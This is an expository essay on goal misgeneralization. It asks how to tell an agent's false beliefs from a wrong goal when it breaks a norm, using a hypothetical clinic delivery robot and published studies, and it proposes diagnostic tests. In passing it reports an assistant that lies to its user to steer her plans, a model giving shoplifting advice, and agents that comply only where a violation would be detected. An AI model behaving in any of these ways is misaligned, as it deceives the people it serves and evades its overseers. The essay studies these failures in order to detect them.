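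Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she tended to meet her friends in restaurants. During the pandemic, the assistant knows that she prefers video calls, but it still pushes for a restaurant and tells her, falsely, that vaccinated people can't catch the disease. Giving the assistant more information about Alice's preferences wouldn't help, because it already knows what she prefers.

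### Wanting to comply and wanting what the rule protects

A robot that aims to follow whatever rule the clinic has differs from one that aims to stay out of occupied rooms. Moral philosophers discuss the same contrast in people, largely because of an argument in Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994). In *Is De Dicto motivation manifestly a no-go?*, Bosco (2025) reviews the debate that followed. Someone who wants to do what is right *de dicto* wants to do whatever turns out to be right, and wants to help a friend only because helping is right. Someone who wants it *de re* wants particular things that are in fact right, such as the friend's welfare, without needing the further thought that they are right.

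Smith used the contrast against externalism, the view that a moral judgement motivates a person only in combination with a separate desire. He observed that a good person's motivation reliably changes when her moral judgement does. In Bosco's example, someone who saw no reason to donate to bee conservation learns about the bee crisis, concludes that she should donate, and becomes more motivated to donate. Smith argued that externalists can explain this only by assuming that she has a basic desire to do whatever is right. But he thought that good people care directly about honesty, justice and their friends, and that someone concerned mainly with rightness as such would be making a fetish of morality.

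The reliable link between judgement and motivation is the part that matters to a robot designer. A robot with the *de dicto* aim of following the clinic's norms will change its behaviour as soon as its beliefs about the rules change, and any mistake it makes about the rules is a mistake of belief. A robot with the *de re* aim of staying out of occupied rooms will respond to learning that a room is occupied, but not to learning that a rule has changed. If the clinic also closes empty rooms for disinfection, this robot will go on entering them. Its goal is wrong if the designers wanted it to follow the clinic's norms, whatever those might be, because it learned one norm in place of that general aim. If they wanted it to keep out of occupied rooms, it has the intended goal. The indifferent robot also has a *de re* aim, but its aim is about lamps.

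The charge of fetishism is about the character of good people, which isn't at issue with a delivery robot, but the robot can have a related practical problem. An agent that aims only at compliance depends entirely on its information about the rules. If it wrongly concludes that the clinic has dropped the rule, it will interrupt appointments that a robot with the direct aim would not.

Some replies to Smith suggest having both kinds of motive. Bosco reports that Jonas Olson treats the desire to do what is right, as such, as a backup for when direct concern is too weak, and that Hallvard Lillehammer argues it keeps a person acting morally while their values change fundamentally. James Dreier describes a person with a desire to desire what is right, which produces new direct desires that then no longer depend on it. A robot built on Dreier's model would be hard to classify, because its aversion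 to lit lamps could start from a belief about the rule and outlast that belief.

### A norm model that only supplies reward

How engineers use a norm model affects whether its mistakes end up in the agent's beliefs or in its goal. In the simplest design, the norm model's scores go into the reward during training, and the finished policy runs without the model. The normative-prior agents GG-pos and GG-mix were built this way. Such an agent has no component that judges norms, unless training happened to produce one inside the policy.

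If an agent of this kind breaks the norm, how we judge it depends on which objective we compare its behavior with. Shah and colleagues, following earlier work by Pedro Ortega and others, separate three objectives. The *ideal* objective is what the designers have in mind, the *design* objective is the one they use to build the system, and the *revealed* objective is the one that best describes what happens. A gap between the ideal and design objectives is reward misspecification, while a gap between the design and revealed objectives is goal misgeneralization.

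Suppose the clinic robot, which has a reward of 10 per delivery and a norm weight of 20, has a norm model that learned to rely on the lamps. The model gives entry into any room with a dark lamp a score of 0.05. One day in the new wing, the robot makes 40 deliveries, 15 of them to rooms in use. Each delivery earns 9 under the learned norm reward, so the day earns 360, the most it could. The day earns only 100 under the real norm, because the 25 deliveries to empty rooms earn 250 and the other 15 lose 150. The robot did everything right by the design objective, which puts the fault in the engineers' reward, but by the ideal objective it competently pursued the wrong thing.

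The choice of yardstick can even give identical agents different labels. Suppose two teams train the same robot in the old wing. One team computes the penalty from the lamps, and the other from a sensor that detects people. Because a lamp was lit exactly when its room was in use, both robots receive the same reward at every step. If they also start from the same network and the same random numbers, they end up identical. In the new wing, both enter occupied rooms. The lamp team's robot does well on its team's reward, so that team has a misspecified reward. The other robot does badly on the sensor team's reward, so that team has a case of goal misgeneralization, though only the reward programs differ.

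It makes more sense to distinguish misspecification from goal misgeneralization by the feedback the agent received, as Shah and colleagues also do. In misspecification the feedback is incorrect, whereas in goal misgeneralization it is correct but fits several goals. Both teams gave correct feedback throughout training, so both robots are cases of goal misgeneralization by this definition. The comic-strip classifier that rated some versions of "shoot robbers" as normative gave incorrect feedback during training, which is a fault in the reward by any criterion.

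In practice, we may not know what feedback an agent received. InstructGPT, a language model, was trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but it still gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues speculate that its training included few harmful requests, so it learned to give informative answers to anything. That would be goal misgeneralization. But the raters were told to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the model did what its feedback rewarded. One of the developers guessed that ratings of such answers were quite inconsistent, and Shah and colleagues leave the case open.

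### A norm model consulted while acting

Other agents consult the norm model each time they choose an action. The text-adventure agent that subtracts 10 from the value of any action classed as immoral does this, as does the method that blends ethical classifiers into a trained agent's choices. In these designs, a wrong score leads directly to a wrong action, and it isn't obvious whether the score is a belief or part of the goal.

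In Shah and colleagues' example, the flight-booking assistant picks the flight with the highest weighted total of cost, stops and night flying. Alice's own weights are −1, −5 and −3, but the assistant learned 1, −5 and 2. Alice's weights give a non-stop night flight costing 8 a total of −11, and a non-stop day flight costing 4 a total of −4. The assistant's weights give them 10 and 4, so it books the night flight. Its information about both flights is correct, so the error is in what it counts as better. If it had the right weights but a timetable that wrongly listed the night flight as a day flight, the error would be in its beliefs.

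A norm model often merges these two kinds of information into one number. A score of 0.05 for a room with a dark lamp could come from a high probability that the room is empty, or from a rule that permits entry into occupied rooms. Engineers could separate the two by building the score from parts:

judged violation = P(in use) × score for entering a room in use + P(empty) × score for entering an empty room

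With the correct rule, entering an occupied room scores 1 and entering an empty room scores 0. A total of 0.05 then means the model put the probability that the room was occupied at 0.05, which is a mistake about the facts. If the model put that probability at 0.95 and the total was still 0.05, its score for entering an occupied room must be about 0.05 at most, which is a mistake about the norm.

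Whether a mistake about the norm also counts as a wrong goal depends on what can correct it. If the norm model stays fixed while the agent acts, and nothing else determines what the agent avoids, the mistaken rule works the same way as the flight assistant's weights. If the model keeps learning about the community's rules, the mistake is an ordinary false belief. Learning the norm in a separate component doesn't guarantee that the agent learns the right rule. Hubinger and colleagues consider systems in which one component is trained only to predict the reward and a fixed search procedure chooses the actions. This rewards accurate prediction for its own sake, but they point out that training still doesn't determine what the component will predict in unfamiliar situations.

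### A fixed aim and revisable rules

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, built agents that keep the aim to comply apart from beliefs about the rules. Each agent maximizes

adjusted reward = own reward − Σ belief in norm × cost of violation × violated, summed over all candidate norms

An agent's belief in a norm is the probability it assigns to that norm being in force. "Violated" is 1 if the agent's conduct breaks the norm and 0 if it doesn't. The costs are fixed and only the beliefs change with experience, so the agent's aim is close to *de dicto*. The agents could see their whole environment, so they had little room for mistakes about the facts, and their main task was to learn the norms.

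The environment was a simulated orchard beside a river. Agents gained reward by eating apples, and the apples grew back more slowly as the river became polluted. Three experienced agents followed five norms. One norm obliged the cleaner to clean the river once it was more than 30% dirty, and another obliged the farmer to pay the cleaner in apples. A newcomer began with a low belief in each of 68 candidate norms and watched the others for 300 steps. Nobody punished anyone. After each step, the newcomer revised its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

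new belief in norm ∝ probability of the others' actions if the norm is in force × old belief

The newcomer calculated that probability by assuming that the others knew the norms and planned around them while pursuing their own interests. An agent that passes up apples on someone else's land therefore provides evidence of a norm against taking them.

The newcomer learned most of the five norms within the 300 steps, while earlier methods needed millions. The exception was the farmer's obligation to pay, for which the newcomer's average belief was only 0.4 at the end. It often wrongly concluded that this norm didn't exist. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan think this was probably because the obligation was hard to satisfy, since the farmer had to run after the cleaner to hand over the apples.

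A newcomer that underestimates how hard it is to pay can wrongly come to doubt that payment is required. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the newcomer's belief in the payment norm is 0.5, and it then watches a stretch in which the farmer doesn't pay. It expects to see this 20% of the time if the norm is in force and 90% of the time if it isn't, so its belief falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.45), or 0.18. If it had allowed for the difficulty of catching the cleaner, it might have expected a norm-abiding farmer to fail to pay 70% of the time, and its belief would have fallen only to 0.44.

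The newcomer wasn't a farmer, so the experiment didn't show it breaking this norm, but a farmer with the same belief probably would. To keep planning manageable, these agents followed a norm only when their belief in it passed a threshold, and otherwise ignored it. The farmer's cost for breaking norms would be unchanged, so the violation wouldn't show a wrong goal. It would, however, come partly from the threshold. Under the full formula, a belief of 0.4 and a violation cost of 20 give an expected penalty of 8, so the farmer would pay whenever paying cost it less than 8.

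By the end, the newcomer had learned 83% of the five real norms on average, but only 32% of the norms it had accepted were real. In some runs, for example, it concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty. The cleaner kept the river from getting that dirty, so the newcomer had never seen anyone move in those conditions. The 32% figure somewhat understates the newcomer's accuracy, since some of the extra norms were near-duplicates of real ones with a different dirt threshold.

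In another experiment, three learners with no norms to copy still came to share norms, many of which served no purpose. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suspect that the cause is the built-in cost of violations, which discourages agents from breaking any rule they believe exists, even a pointless one. Smith's objection to caring about rightness as such has some force against these agents.

Their experiments left out sanctions, which they note would provide both evidence that a norm exists and a motive to comply with it. A reprimand can therefore work in either of the ways a lamp can. If a robot used the nurse's reprimands as evidence about the rule, it still has reason to follow the rule after she leaves, but not if it was only avoiding reprimands.

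### Doubts about the division

A belief that no evidence can change can be hard to distinguish from a goal. Suppose the mistaken robot detects voices, meets patients and receives reprimands, and still treats every dark lamp as a sign of an empty room. It will go wherever the indifferent robot goes. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* uses the word "delusion" for an obviously false belief that an agent cannot reject, and a robot whose network no longer changes after training could easily have one. But a fixed belief can affect more than one decision. If the robot also tells the cleaners which rooms are free, the mistaken robot will send them into occupied rooms with dark lamps, whereas the indifferent robot may report those rooms correctly and enter them anyway. If a robot only makes deliveries, there may be no other decision to examine, in which case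 the objection succeeds and calling the robot's fixed response a belief adds nothing.

A neural network trained end to end, from sensors to movements, may also have no separate beliefs and goals. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a grid where collecting apples earned reward, touching a monster lost reward, and shields gave protection but no reward. Monsters were almost always present during the 25-step training episodes. In 200-step tests, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Shah and colleagues class this as a wrong goal. They also describe a range of possible goals, from always preferring shields to preferring them only when monsters are present, and place the agent somewhere in the middle. But an agent that still expected monsters would collect shields too, and different strengths of expectation would produce the same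 range of behaviour.

Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent had an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward. They found that the actor learned to head in a direction, while the critic learned to value a location. An engineer who looked for the agent's goal in the critic would have found a proxy that the agent's moves didn't follow.

Beliefs and goals can still be distinguished in an agent that has no separate parts for them, if the distinction concerns how the agent would respond to information. But the distinction is then a matter of degree, and for some agents there is no answer to whether a norm belongs to their beliefs or their goal. The CoinRun agents had no memory from one moment to the next, so nothing they met in a new level could have corrected a false belief. It is more accurate to say that they responded to the wrong feature, and to leave open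 whether they misread a cue or had the wrong goal.

A single faulty component can cause both a wrong goal and a loss of capability. In one test world in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, an agent has to collect a sword and a shield, neither of which it can drop, before it meets a monster. To plan, it generates imagined situations and aims for them. About 3% of these could never occur in the game. Another 5% or so could occur but were out of reach from the agent's position, such as a situation in which it doesn't have the sword it has already picked up. An agent that misjudges what it can reach may set off for one of these bad targets and fail to get there, which looks like both a wrong goal and a capability failure. The thesis addresses both problems with one component that learns to estimate whether the agent can reach a target.

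A shared cause doesn't make the two failures the same. A cracked camera could make the clinic robot both scrape door frames and overlook patients. In the sword-and-shield world, the agent still aims to defeat the monster, as its designers intended. It chooses a bad intermediate target because it has a false belief about what it can reach. The objection does show that a successful repair is weak evidence of the cause. If engineers retrain one component and the clinic robot stops entering occupied rooms, they may have corrected a belief, changed an aim, or both.

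## Why behaviour can leave the cause open, and which tests settle it

The robot that misreads dark lamps and the robot that only avoids lit ones can take the same route through every room in the clinic. Suppose a robot can save time by cutting through a room on its way to a delivery. In this invented example, the shortcut adds 1 to the robot's score, and entering a room in use subtracts 10.

Robot A is the mistaken robot. It charges itself 10 for entering a room in use, as the clinic intended, but it judges occupancy by the lamp alone. It puts the probability that a room is in use at 0.95 if the lamp is lit and at 0.02 if the lamp is dark. Robot B is the indifferent robot. It always knows whether a room is in use, but it charges itself 10 for entering a room with a lit lamp and nothing for entering one with a dark lamp. Each robot takes the shortcut if its total is above zero:

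robot A's total = 1 − 10 × probability that the room is in use

robot B's total = 1 − 10 if the lamp is lit, or 1 if the lamp is dark

| Lamp | Room | Robot A's total | Robot B's total | What both robots do | Result by the clinic's norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lit | In use | −8.5 | −9 | Stay out | 0 |
| Lit | Empty | −8.5 | −9 | Stay out | 0, though entering would have earned 1 |
| Dark | In use | 0.8 | 1 | Enter | −9 |
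| Dark | Empty | 0.8 | 1 | Enter | 1 |

In the old wing, every lit room was in use and every dark room was empty, so both robots did what the clinic wanted. When a lit room is empty or a dark room is in use, both robots make the same mistakes. An engineer who recorded only their routes couldn't tell them apart, however long she watched.

Raising the shortcut's value to 9.7 would distinguish these two robots, because robot A would then enter a room with a lit lamp (9.7 − 9.5 = 0.2) and robot B would not (9.7 − 10 = −0.3). But a version of robot B with penalties of 9.5 for a lit lamp and 0.2 for a dark one would reach the same totals as robot A at any value of the shortcut. The route depends only on probability multiplied by penalty, so a different penalty can always make up for a different belief.

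The robots give different answers when someone gives them another job. Suppose a receptionist in the new wing, where all the lamps are dark, asks each robot to stand in the corridor and count the people in a room where a doctor is examining a patient. Robot B answers two, and robot A, which goes by the lamp, answers none. If 8 of the wing's 20 rooms are in use, robot B will report 8, while robot A's estimates will add up to 0.4 of a room (20 × 0.02). Robot B has no reason to answer wrongly, because it penalises itself for entering rooms with lit lamps, not for anything it reports.

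This inference assumes that a robot uses the same occupancy estimate for counting as for driving. Several general results show why the inference needs some assumption of this kind.

### What choices reveal about a goal

Inverse reinforcement learning usually finds many reward functions that fit the same behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate two reasons for this. The first is harmless, because adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, doesn't change the best behaviour. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, for example, create the same incentives as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The second, which they call experimental unidentifiability, arises because the agent hasn't yet faced a choice that would distinguish between the reward functions.

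In one example, an agent in a walled grid always takes the shortest path to a square *x*. Only *x* may be rewarding, or another square, *y*, may also be rewarding, with the agent passing through it whenever it lies on a shortest path to *x*. Moving the walls shows which explanation is right. In one new layout, the agent's path shows that *y* is rewarding, and in another, the agent prefers *y* when *y* is at most 4 steps away and *x* is at least 11 steps away.

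Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can set up any environment needs only a few to estimate an agent's rewards accurately. She first gives the agent choices between pairs of squares, many pairs at a time, and halves the candidates for best and worst square in each round. Then, for every other square, she lets the agent choose between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and worst squares. She adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent, which shows what the square is worth on a scale from 0 to 1. For 100 squares and an accuracy of 0.01, this takes about 21 environments. Real experimenters have less control, so the researchers also ran simulations in which they could only add or remove walls on a 10-by-10 grid. The highest reward was 10, and the best estimate from a single maze was off by more than 5 for at least one square. Estimates improved when the researchers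 used a series of mazes, chosen to rule out as many reward functions as possible.

All of this assumes that the agent behaves optimally in each environment, which robot A does not. If engineers tried every combination of lamps and people, they would find that robot A's route depended only on the lamps. If they used a method that assumes optimal behaviour, they would have to infer that its goal concerned the lamps, and they would mistake robot A for robot B with growing confidence.

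Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped the assumption of optimality. They describe an agent as a reward function plus a *planner*, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes any biases and false beliefs. Robot A has the intended reward and a planner that trusts lamps, while robot B has a reward about lamps and an accurate planner. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and produce the observed behaviour.

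Preferring the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour doesn't rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Because each pair must generate the behaviour, its program can't be much shorter than one for the behaviour itself, and some absurd pairs are hardly longer than that. One combines a reward of zero everywhere with a planner that outputs exactly this behaviour, and another gives a reward of 1 for doing whatever the agent does. Reversing both parts of a sensible pair, so that the clinic robot wants to interrupt appointments but reliably picks the worst way of doing it, also adds almost nothing to the program's length.

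They also argue, less convincingly, that the explanation people would accept is much longer than the absurd ones. They call this a conjecture and support it mainly with the complexity of human biases, but a clinic robot may have no such complexity. Even if the conjecture fails for machines, simplicity is a poor way to choose between Robots A and B, because both have short descriptions and one could choose a programming language that makes either the shorter.

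More observation may not help either, because the theorem already assumes complete knowledge of what the agent does in every situation, including how it answers when asked to count. A sceptic could still say that robot A knows about the doctor and patient and has a separate goal of reporting what the lamp indicates. Ruling this out requires an assumption about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which observation alone can't supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, in a sense unrelated to the clinic's norms. They note that people constantly judge each other's preferences and often agree, so people must share such assumptions. The assumption that the robot uses the same estimate to act and to answer is fairly modest, and in a machine engineers can partly check it by looking inside.

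### Why bets don't always reveal beliefs

Decision theorists have met the same problem when trying to learn what someone believes. The standard method is to offer bets, because a person who would rather bet on rain than on sunshine presumably thinks rain is more likely. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, describes an expert who thinks a certain candidate will win an election but regards his victory as such a disaster that no winnings would matter to her if it happened. Her bets will mislead anyone who uses them to forecast the result. The difficulty is *state-dependent utility*, meaning that a prize's value to a person depends on which outcome occurs.

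In another of his examples, Mr. Smith is a surgeon whose wife is about to have an operation that will either cure or kill her. He thinks each outcome has a probability of 0.5. If she dies, he will become more cautious, and a prize of *x* will be worth only the square root of *x* to him. He can bet either on her death or on one particular course of recovery that has a probability of 0.1. With a prize of 100, the bet on recovery is worth 10 to him (0.1 × 100) and the bet on her death is worth 5 (0.5 × 10), so he seems to think that recovery is more likely. With a prize of 9, the bets are worth 0.9 and 1.5, so he seems to think her death is more likely, even though his beliefs are the same in both cases.

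The two versions of the clinic robot that reach identical totals are an example of this. Baccelli concludes that identifying beliefs requires information about preferences beyond the choices people make. His later work, *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019), disputes the views that the problem affects every way of modelling belief equally and that it can be solved only when the person can influence the outcome. One practical way around the problem is to ask about something related in which the person has no stake. For the robot, this means counting people from the corridor.

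### What the training record leaves out

These results concern an observer watching a finished agent, while the lemma by Friedl and colleagues on ambiguous training environments concerns how such an agent is produced. Their framework describes an agent only by what it does in each situation, so if we consider only routes, robots A and B are the same agent. A method that selects only for good behaviour in the old wing cannot distinguish that agent from a robot that perceives the rooms correctly and follows the norm. Which one it produces depends on factors the lemma does not specify, such as which features a network learns most easily.

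Penalties are also limited because training penalises a violation only if something detects it, as Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*. An agent that always complies and one that complies only where violations would be noticed therefore both receive no penalty, and the training records can't distinguish them. Baum and colleagues claim only that the records can't rule out conditional compliance, not that every trained agent complies conditionally. The robot that was avoiding reprimands has the same clean record from the old wing as a robot that was keeping out of occupied rooms. To tell them apart, the clinic needs a record of room entries from a time when nobody was at the desk.

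### Vary the cue and the fact separately

The most direct test is to break the link between lamps and occupancy that held in training. Engineers can light lamps over empty rooms, switch them off over occupied ones, and record whether the robot responds to the lamp or to occupancy. They can also vary whether the nurse is at her desk and whether the doors are glass. If entry depends on the lamp regardless of these other conditions, that rules out the explanations based on glass doors and reprimands. If entry depends on occupancy only while the nurse is there, the robot was probably avoiding reprimands.

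The test has to leave the robot a real choice. *NormAct* (2026), a set of 550 household and public scenarios for testing whether agents follow unstated norms, has four requirements that also work well here. The evidence that makes the norm relevant has to be visible to the agent, because otherwise a violation may show only that the agent couldn't have known. The job has to be achievable both with and without a violation. The evaluators have to score the job and the compliance separately. Finally, complying has to require the agent to change what it does, or an agent that ignores the norm will pass by accident. Li and colleagues guard against that in *NormGym* by arranging every test episode so that the shortest path breaks the rule.

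They also checked whether the agent might merely be copying cues. They took eight norms that the language model GPT-5.6 Sol followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an extra habit that was unrelated to the norm and drew no sanctions. The model never named the habit as the norm, and its success stayed at 100% on six of the eight. Its success fell on the other two, where the habit evidently interfered.

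Changing one feature often changes another. After moving the coin in CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues had to run further experiments to check whether the agents were heading for the tall wall at the end of each level or simply to the right. In the clinic, an occupied room is also a noisy one, so a robot that passes this test might be avoiding noise. Even a perfectly run test of this kind identifies only the feature that controls the behaviour, so it gives the same result for robots A and B, which both follow the lamp.

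### Use the same perception for another task

We can separate the two explanations by giving the robot a job that requires it to know whether rooms are occupied but gives it no reason to care about lamps, such as counting people from the corridor or reporting free rooms to the cleaners. If the robot consistently gets occupancy wrong in the dark wing across several such jobs, it very probably has a false belief about whether those rooms are occupied.

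A correct count is less conclusive. A network might learn to count with its camera and, through a separate pathway, to steer by the lamps. Such a robot would answer "two" and then drive in, as robot B does, but it would be odd to say that it knew the room was in use and ignored this, because the information never reached the part that steers. A wrong count can also mislead, since the robot may be bad at counting. Engineers can check for that by asking it about rooms in the old wing with the lamps covered.

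How the robot learned to answer matters too. Friedl and colleagues describe an agent that learns to judge whether computer code is correct from labels supplied by a human engineer. Even if every label is right, the agent may learn either to report correctness or to predict the engineer's verdict. The two behave differently only on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to spot. Friedl and colleagues prove that perfect feedback during training can't rule out an agent that predicts the evaluator, if the evaluator would make mistakes elsewhere and the training method doesn't favour some equally capable agents over others. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training in a pattern the agent can learn, every fully capable agent ends up predicting the evaluator.

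Suppose the clinic trained its robot to report occupied rooms and a clerk checked the reports against a panel of lamp signals. The robot might have learned to report whatever the clerk would accept. In the new wing it would then call every dark room empty, as robot A does, even if it could hear the patients. So this test should use a job that the robot learned without the lamps.

### Tell it the fact

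If the robot can receive messages, engineers can tell it that a particular dark room is in use. Like the news that the lamps aren't connected, this should change robot A's route but not robot B's, provided robot A trusts the message enough. Robot A starts with a probability of 0.02 that the room is in use, and takes the shortcut as long as that probability is below 0.1. To raise it past 0.1, the message has to be at least 5.5 times as likely to arrive when the room is in use as when it isn't.

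Suppose a source reports "in use" for 90% of occupied rooms and 10% of empty ones. Its message raises robot A's probability that the room is in use to about 0.16, for an expected cost of 1.6, and robot A stays out. If the figures are 80% and 20%, the probability reaches only 0.08 and robot A goes in. An observer would be wrong to conclude that robot A didn't care whether the room was in use. The more reliable the cue was in training, the stronger the contrary evidence must be to keep the robot out. A robot that had learned to put the probability at 0.001 for a dark lamp would need a message 111 times as likely when the room is in use as when it is empty.

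A message can also work for the wrong reason. "Room 12 is in use", spoken by the nurse, sounds much like the start of a reprimand, so the robot that avoids reprimands may turn back. Sending the information through the appointment calendar instead helps prevent this. Another precaution is to also test the opposite message, by telling the robot that a room with a lit lamp is empty. Robot A should then take the shortcut and robot B should still refuse. Nobody could mistake this message for a reprimand, but it needs a very reliable source, because robot A's probability that the room is occupied has to fall from 0.95 to below 0.1.

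### Tell it the norm

Telling the robot what the rule is tests a different belief. A robot that aims to comply but thinks the rule is "keep out when the lamp is lit" should change its behaviour when the clinic tells it that the rule concerns rooms in use. Robot A won't change, because it already has the rule right and is wrong about the rooms. Robot B won't either, because it was never trying to follow the clinic's rule. Improvement after this message therefore suggests that the robot was mistaken about the norm. The language model in *NormGym* showed this kind of improvement, following hidden norms far better once Li and colleagues stated them.

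That inference is safest when the instruction only supplies information. Many language models learn in training to do what the prompt asks, so stating a norm can give the model an aim as well as a fact. If a model had noticed a rule but ignored it until the prompt stated it, the test would wrongly suggest that its earlier violations came from ignorance. Asking the model beforehand what it thinks the rule is gives some protection against this. Testers also need to give the two kinds of message separately. "Keep out of rooms in use, and don't rely on the lamps, because they aren't connected" would change the behaviour of both robot A and the robot with the wrong rule, so the clinic couldn't tell which of the two it had.

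### Let it see its mistake

A robot that enters a room with a dark lamp and finds a patient inside has evidence that a dark lamp doesn't mean an empty room. If it aims to keep out of rooms in use, it should then trust dark lamps less and change its route. The anti-expert experiment was roughly this kind of test. The penalties were the evidence, and the agent kept following its partner despite them.

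How quickly a belief should change depends on how much experience lies behind it. Suppose robot A gives its estimate of 0.02 the weight of 500 earlier rooms with dark lamps, 10 of them in use, and then finds somebody in every such room it enters. The estimate passes 0.1 only at the 45th interrupted appointment (55/545). If the estimate rested on 50 rooms, five interruptions would be enough. A clinic that ended the test after a dozen interruptions would blame a wrong goal, even though the robot had revised its belief correctly. The test is meaningless for an agent with a fixed network and no memory.

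Li and colleagues recorded a clearer failure to revise in agents that wrote down what they took the norm to be after each step. At one point GPT-5.6 Sol believed that nobody may move within a distance of 6 from a member of another group. Over the next 56 steps it observed 173 such moves by other agents, none of which drew a sanction, but it dropped the belief only when its own move drew one. In general, the models' beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations and hardly at all after watching others comply. A failure to revise is weak evidence of a wrong goal, because here the model was wrong about the rule and had not used the evidence from other agents' moves.

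A change in behaviour after a penalty is also ambiguous. If the nurse reprimands the robot when it meets the patient, and the robot then keeps out, it may have learned something about rooms, or about the rule, or only that this corridor now has a nurse. If the agent is still being trained, the penalty may also change its goal directly. The test is informative when the robot instead meets patients who say nothing.

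### Raise the task gain

Outbidding differs from the other explanations in that a robot that knows the room is in use stays out when there is little to gain. Baum and colleagues observe that a large enough gain outweighs the penalty even when the violation is certain to be noticed. The test is to start with a very small gain and raise it in steps. When the room is occupied and the lamp is dark, robot A enters as soon as the gain passes 0.2, and robot B enters at any gain above zero. If violations persist when there is almost nothing to gain, the gain doesn't cause them.

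The gain at which the robot switches doesn't determine the size of its penalty for breaking the norm, however. A robot that starts to go in at a gain of 2 may be certain that the room is in use and apply a penalty of 2, or it may apply the full penalty of 10 and assign a 20% chance to someone being inside. Letting the robot see that someone is in the room distinguishes the two cases, because it raises that probability to near certainty. Any agent that weighs the norm against the job will violate the norm at some gain. A violation at a gain of a million therefore shows that the norm has a finite weight, which the designers knew when they chose it, and doesn't show that the agent failed to learn the norm.

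A trained policy responds to a higher gain only if its inputs show the gain, for instance through an "urgent" label on the package that also appeared in training. If engineers change only the number in the reward program after training, the policy will behave as before, and the engineers may wrongly rule out outbidding.

### Examine internal representations

Engineers can also train a small classifier, known as a probe, to predict from the network's internal activity whether a room is in use. If the probe succeeds in rooms with dark lamps, the network contains the information, which counts against the idea that the robot couldn't tell. If it fails, the robot may lack the information or store it in a form that this probe can't read.

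However, the network may carry a good estimate of occupancy that doesn't influence steering, and a powerful probe can work out occupancy for itself from raw sounds that the network merely passes along. Engineers can learn more by changing the internal estimate and seeing whether the route changes, much as researchers did when they erased a false note about towers from an agent's memory files. If they set the estimate to "in use" and the robot stays out, its goal does concern rooms in use and the mistake was in its estimate. This is like telling the robot that the room is in use, except that the result doesn't depend on how far the robot trusts the messenger. The test does require finding a representation that guides action, unlike the one in CoinRun's critic.

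### What each explanation predicts

Each test in the table uses an occupied room with a dark lamp and no nurse nearby, unless the test changes those conditions. Five of the six explanations come from the new wing example, and the sixth is that the robot believes the rule itself is about lamps. "Enters" means the violation continues.

No single test separates all six causes. Telling the robot the fact identifies the misreading, telling it the norm identifies the mistake about the rule, and raising the gain from near zero identifies outbidding. The robot that avoids lit lamps and the robot that avoids reprimands respond alike to almost everything, so separating them requires putting the nurse back at her desk and lighting some lamps over empty rooms. All the predictions assume a single cause, reliable messages and enough time to learn. A robot that partly distrusts the calendar, or is somewhat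 averse to both lit lamps and occupied rooms, will give results in between.

| Test | Cannot detect glass doors | Mistaken about the room (robot A) | Mistaken about the rule | Avoids lit lamps (robot B) | Avoids reprimands | Outbidding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vary lamp, occupancy, nurse and door: what decides entry? | The type of door | The lamp | The lamp | The lamp | Occupancy, but only with the nurse there | Occupancy, but only at a low gain |
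| Ask it to count the people inside | Probably right | Wrong | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Tell it the room is in use | Enters | Stays out | Enters | Enters | Enters | Enters |
| Tell it the norm | Enters | Enters | Stays out | Enters | Enters | Enters |
| Let it meet patients, with no reprimand | Enters | Comes to distrust dark lamps | Enters | Enters | Enters | Enters |
| Raise the task gain from near zero | Enters at any gain | Enters above 0.2 | Enters at any gain | Enters at any gain | Enters at any gain | Enters only above its price |
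| Read its internal estimate of occupancy, then set it to "in use" | Probably reads "in use"; no effect | Reads "empty"; stays out after the change | Reads "in use"; no effect | Reads "in use"; no effect | Reads "in use"; no effect | Reads "in use"; no effect |

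## Hard cases from navigation agents: preferring the wrong feature

Several of these tests need an agent that can take a message, remember a mistake or do a second job. The best-known examples of wrong goals come from small networks that can do none of these things. They receive a picture of a maze or a platform game and choose the next move. Some of them went to the wrong object because of how they detected objects, which makes it doubtful that they had a wrong goal.

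### A yellow line, a yellow gem and a red line

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a randomly placed yellow diagonal line in a maze. They then put it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so it could match the training target in colour or shape but not both. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time (102 trials), excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to reach it.

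In an earlier account of these experiments, Koch, Langosco and colleagues put this case in a different category from CoinRun. The CoinRun agent had learned to pursue a direction of movement instead of the coin. In the line-and-gem maze, the agent's observations contained several features that each identified the target, and the target's position played no part.

The maze experiment also differs from CoinRun in that the yellow line was absent from the test mazes, while the coin was still in the CoinRun levels when the agent ran past it. In training, the agent was rewarded only for reaching something that was both yellow and a line, so the reward doesn't determine which feature was the goal. Langosco and colleagues accept this, and call the result goal misgeneralization only if the agent is meant to collect lines and not gems. An experimenter who wanted the agent to collect yellow things would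 count the same 89% as success.

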